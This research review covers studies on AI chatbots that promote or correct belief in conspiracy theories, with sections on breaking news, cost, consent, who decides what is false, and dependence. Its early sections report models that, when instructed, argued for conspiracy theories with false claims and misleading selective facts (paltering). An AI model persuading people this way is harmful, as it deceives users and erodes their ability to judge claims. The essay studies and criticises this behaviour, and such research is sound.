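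But 64% is a lot for an AI instructed to tell the truth. The instruction reduced the share of false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories from 23% to 6%, but the AI could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, a technique called paltering. For example, someone promoting a theory about a politician's death could truthfully list everyone who benefited from the death, and a fact-checker who examined each claim separately would find little to object to.

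The fourth experiment also suggests that lies aren't essential to persuasion. When promoting theories, Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims 41% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time, yet Claude raised belief more than Gemini did.

An accuracy instruction helps only if whoever runs the chatbot wants to give it. A developer can build something similar into the model, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-5.2. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories and allowed it to invent evidence, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 16%. Participants' belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. The other three companies' models complied at least 88% of the time, though all four companies have since released newer models. Built-in protection won't stop a group that can retrain a model, as the first experiment showed.

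### People who already believe

Uncertain people are the easiest to persuade, whether for or against a theory. Costello and colleagues chose them to avoid comparing believers who had been talked out of a theory with sceptics who had been talked into one, who are very different kinds of people. Their results therefore can't show whether AI could make a believer more certain or a firm sceptic less certain.

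Correction has been tested on beliefs more closely tied to identity. The original conspiracy dialogues worked on people who called their theory important to their worldview, though usually less well. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) tested correction on a belief with an obvious link to party. The study recruited 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Confidence in those claims fell more among people who had an AI fact-check them before the 2024 election than among people who had an unrelated conversation or simply read that their claim was wrong.

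In one version of the conversation, the AI tailored its information to the person's claim, and in another it tailored its arguments to their values. Their effects didn't differ significantly. Like the poor results of moral reframing in the British experiments, this counts somewhat against the idea that people were mainly protecting their identity. The strongest deniers changed their minds most, which also seems to count against that idea, though they had the most room to change and regression to the mean may explain part of the difference.

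Even so, identity could give some falsehoods an advantage. Suppose an AI can move people 12 points in either direction on an ordinary claim, and that loyalty makes unwelcome arguments a third less effective. A falsehood that flatters a group would move its members the full 12 points, but a correction would move them back only 8. If the falsehood insulted the group, the correction would have the advantage. To measure this, researchers would have to make up two rumours, one about each party, and have an AI promote and then correct both among Democrats and Republicans.

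### Correcting a story while it is still breaking

Conspiracy theories often appear within hours of an event, when there is little evidence to correct them with. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested corrections in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

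The Trump attack was an especially hard case because the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. Within a week, 11% of Americans in a national survey believed that the attack had been staged, and 12% believed that Democratic operatives had planned it. The researchers recruited 472 people who held conspiratorial views about the Trump attack and 1,042 who held them about Kirk's death. Some talked with a version of Google's Gemini that tried to change their minds, some read a list of 15 facts with sources such as Fox News and CNN, and others debated with Gemini whether cats or dogs make better companions.

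| | Attempt on Trump | Killing of Kirk |
|---|---|---|
| People with conspiratorial views | 472 | 1,042 |
| Fall in belief, compared with the chat about pets (points) | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Fall in belief, compared with the list of facts (points) | 5.6 | 6.5 |

Republicans believed the theories more strongly than Democrats at the start, but the researchers found no reliable difference between the parties in how well the conversation worked. In the Trump experiment, a difference at least as large as the one observed would appear by chance about one time in 13 if party had no effect, so a modest difference is still possible. In the Kirk experiment, the estimated difference was almost exactly zero.

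The effects were smaller than the 12 to 17 points in the original experiments on conspiracy theories, possibly because there was less evidence to draw on. When discussing the assassination attempt on Trump, the AI relied less on facts than it did with older theories. It more often asked questions, recommended reliable sources, and pointed out that unanswered questions aren't proof of a plot. These methods may work best on new theories, because their believers don't have much evidence either.

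The corrections may also have made people less likely to believe conspiracy theories about later attacks, but the evidence is mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, the authorities found another gunman hiding on Trump's property. A new survey was answered by 270 believers from the first experiment. Those who had talked with the AI about the first attempt had about half the odds of thinking that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about the second. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked about an attack on a church in Michigan and found no such effect.

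AI can wrongly correct people about breaking news. In 34 conversations, the model wrongly claimed that Kirk had not been murdered. Its training had presumably ended before his death, so it treated a true report as a rumour. A chatbot that corrects people about current events therefore needs access to the news, and even then the first reports may be wrong.

### Who would choose to be corrected?

All of these experiments used participants recruited through online survey services, so they can't show how many believers would seek out a correction. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that getting people to talk to an AI about conspiracies is "a substantial challenge."

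Some participants quit partway through even in the experiments. In the experiment on Trump, 32 people quit the corrective conversation, compared with three who quit the chat about pets and none who quit reading the list of facts. The researchers had assigned twice as many people to the correction as to either alternative, but that explains only a small part of the gap. Outside an experiment, with no survey to finish, more people would probably quit.

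The Decoder's *Tailored AI counter evidence can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, study finds* mentions offering believers AI conversations on platforms they already use, or buying targeted advertisements that lead to these conversations. In their advertising trial, Chen and colleagues paid $3.68 for each conversation about college fees that they got through Meta. In the first of the original conspiracy experiments, the conversation moved about 24 in every 100 believers below the midpoint of the belief scale. At those rates, bringing one believer below the midpoint would cost roughly $15.

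But that assumes everyone who responds believes the theory. If only one in ten did, the cost would be about $150. Committed believers may also be the least likely to click on an offer to discuss their theory with a technology company's chatbot.

Someone who asks a chatbot whether a rumour is true has usually not made up their mind. Corrections that people seek out would therefore mostly reach people like the uncertain participants in the experiments where AI promoted conspiracy theories, who were as easy to mislead as to correct. People who can choose between chatbots may also prefer one that agrees with them, since participants found the AI more collaborative when it promoted their theory.

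For these people, the way widely used products answer ordinary questions matters most. A special debunking mode may be unnecessary, because Costello and colleagues found that an AI told only to inform people changed their beliefs as much as one told to persuade them. But ordinary products don't always give accurate answers. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026) presents research on the AI summaries that often appear at the top of Google's search results. People see these summaries without asking for them, so the summaries reach more people than a debunking chatbot would, but they can spread a conspiracy theory or correct it.

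The benefit of a chatbot also depends on what people would have done without it. Ben Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* describes two studies, one American and one British, on subjects such as crime, vaccines and immigration. People who used a chatbot had more accurate beliefs afterward than people who looked nothing up, but no more accurate than people who searched the internet. In another study, fact-checks by an early version of ChatGPT worked less well than ones written by human researchers, though newer models may do better. If someone would otherwise have read a good article on the subject, the benefit of asking a chatbot is smaller than the 12 points in an experiment suggest.

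Researchers could measure how many people choose to check claims by adding a "check this claim" button below posts for a random half of a social network's users. They would need to record who presses it, how long those people stay, and what everyone in both groups believes a month later.

### Who decides what is false?

An AI that corrects millions of people gives much power to whoever decides what counts as an error. Researchers have mostly avoided this problem by picking claims that are almost certainly false. But when Costello and colleagues let people choose their own theories, an automated fact-check rated 91% as false and 2% as true, with the rest in between. A common choice was that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which scientists still debate. The AI argued against whatever theory it was assigned, and it would probably have been quite good at talking people out of a true one.

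The sponsor of a correction may also have a stake in the result. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, supported the study in which Rabb and colleagues used AI to weaken belief in conspiracy theories about Jews. Those theories are false and have done enormous harm, so few people would object to correcting them. But a government could use the same method against claims that merely embarrass it.

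One reply is that a chatbot can't avoid influencing people by being evasive, because even a vague answer about whether the Moon landings were faked affects what the user believes. This is a good reason to answer accurately, but a weaker one to seek out believers and try to change their minds, which requires stronger evidence that they are wrong. Operators could reduce the danger by publishing the chatbot's instructions, linking to its sources, and letting it concede when a user has a point. They could also test regularly whether it argues people out of suspicions that turned out to be justified, such as those about real government cover-ups.

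### Consent

Another objection is that people who open a chatbot for help with a recipe haven't agreed to have their beliefs corrected. With targeted advertisements, an advertiser also has to work out from someone's online behaviour that they believe a conspiracy theory, which many people would find intrusive even if everything the chatbot told them were true.

The simplest remedy is for the chatbot to state its aim and let people decline. This seems to weaken the effect only slightly for conspiracy theories, but the warnings that Orchinik and Rand tested roughly halved it for political questions. An honest operator should accept that loss, because political questions often have no single correct answer and people have good reason to be on their guard. The bigger problem is that those who decline will include many of the people most in need of correction.

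The law gives only limited guidance on how AI may correct beliefs. The EU's AI Act bans "manipulative or deceptive techniques" that lead people to harmful decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made. Tappin points out that neither the Act nor its guidelines specify what "otherwise" means. It could mean no AI at all, a different version of the same AI, or whatever else the person might have read. An open correction based on accurate evidence is unlikely to break this rule, but a hidden one based on invented evidence might.

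### Dependence

People who rely on AI to tell them what is true may get worse at recognising when they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions designed so that the AI's advice would be wrong, and let them decline to answer. With AI available, people almost stopped declining. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, and nearly twice as confident. Paying people for accuracy and penalising mistakes helped, but those with AI still declined far less often than those without it.

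This is a serious problem for correcting false beliefs during breaking news, when the right answer is often that nobody knows yet. It also makes deception more dangerous, because people seem to trust AI slightly more after it misleads them than after it corrects them.

The strongest reply is that Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions the AI would get wrong. Their experiments show the harm of depending on an AI when it fails, but someone who relies on a usually accurate AI could still end up with fewer false beliefs overall. People also depend on doctors, newspapers and friends for most of what they know.

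That reply is less reassuring if millions of people depend on the same few models, because they could all make the same mistake. A chatbot could reduce the risk by admitting when the evidence is thin and asking people what would change their minds, as Gemini did after the attempt on Trump's life. It is still unclear whether this teaches people to judge claims for themselves. Rani and colleagues' month-long study found no lasting improvement in people's ability to tell real news from fake on their own, so the chatbot may have to keep correcting the same people.
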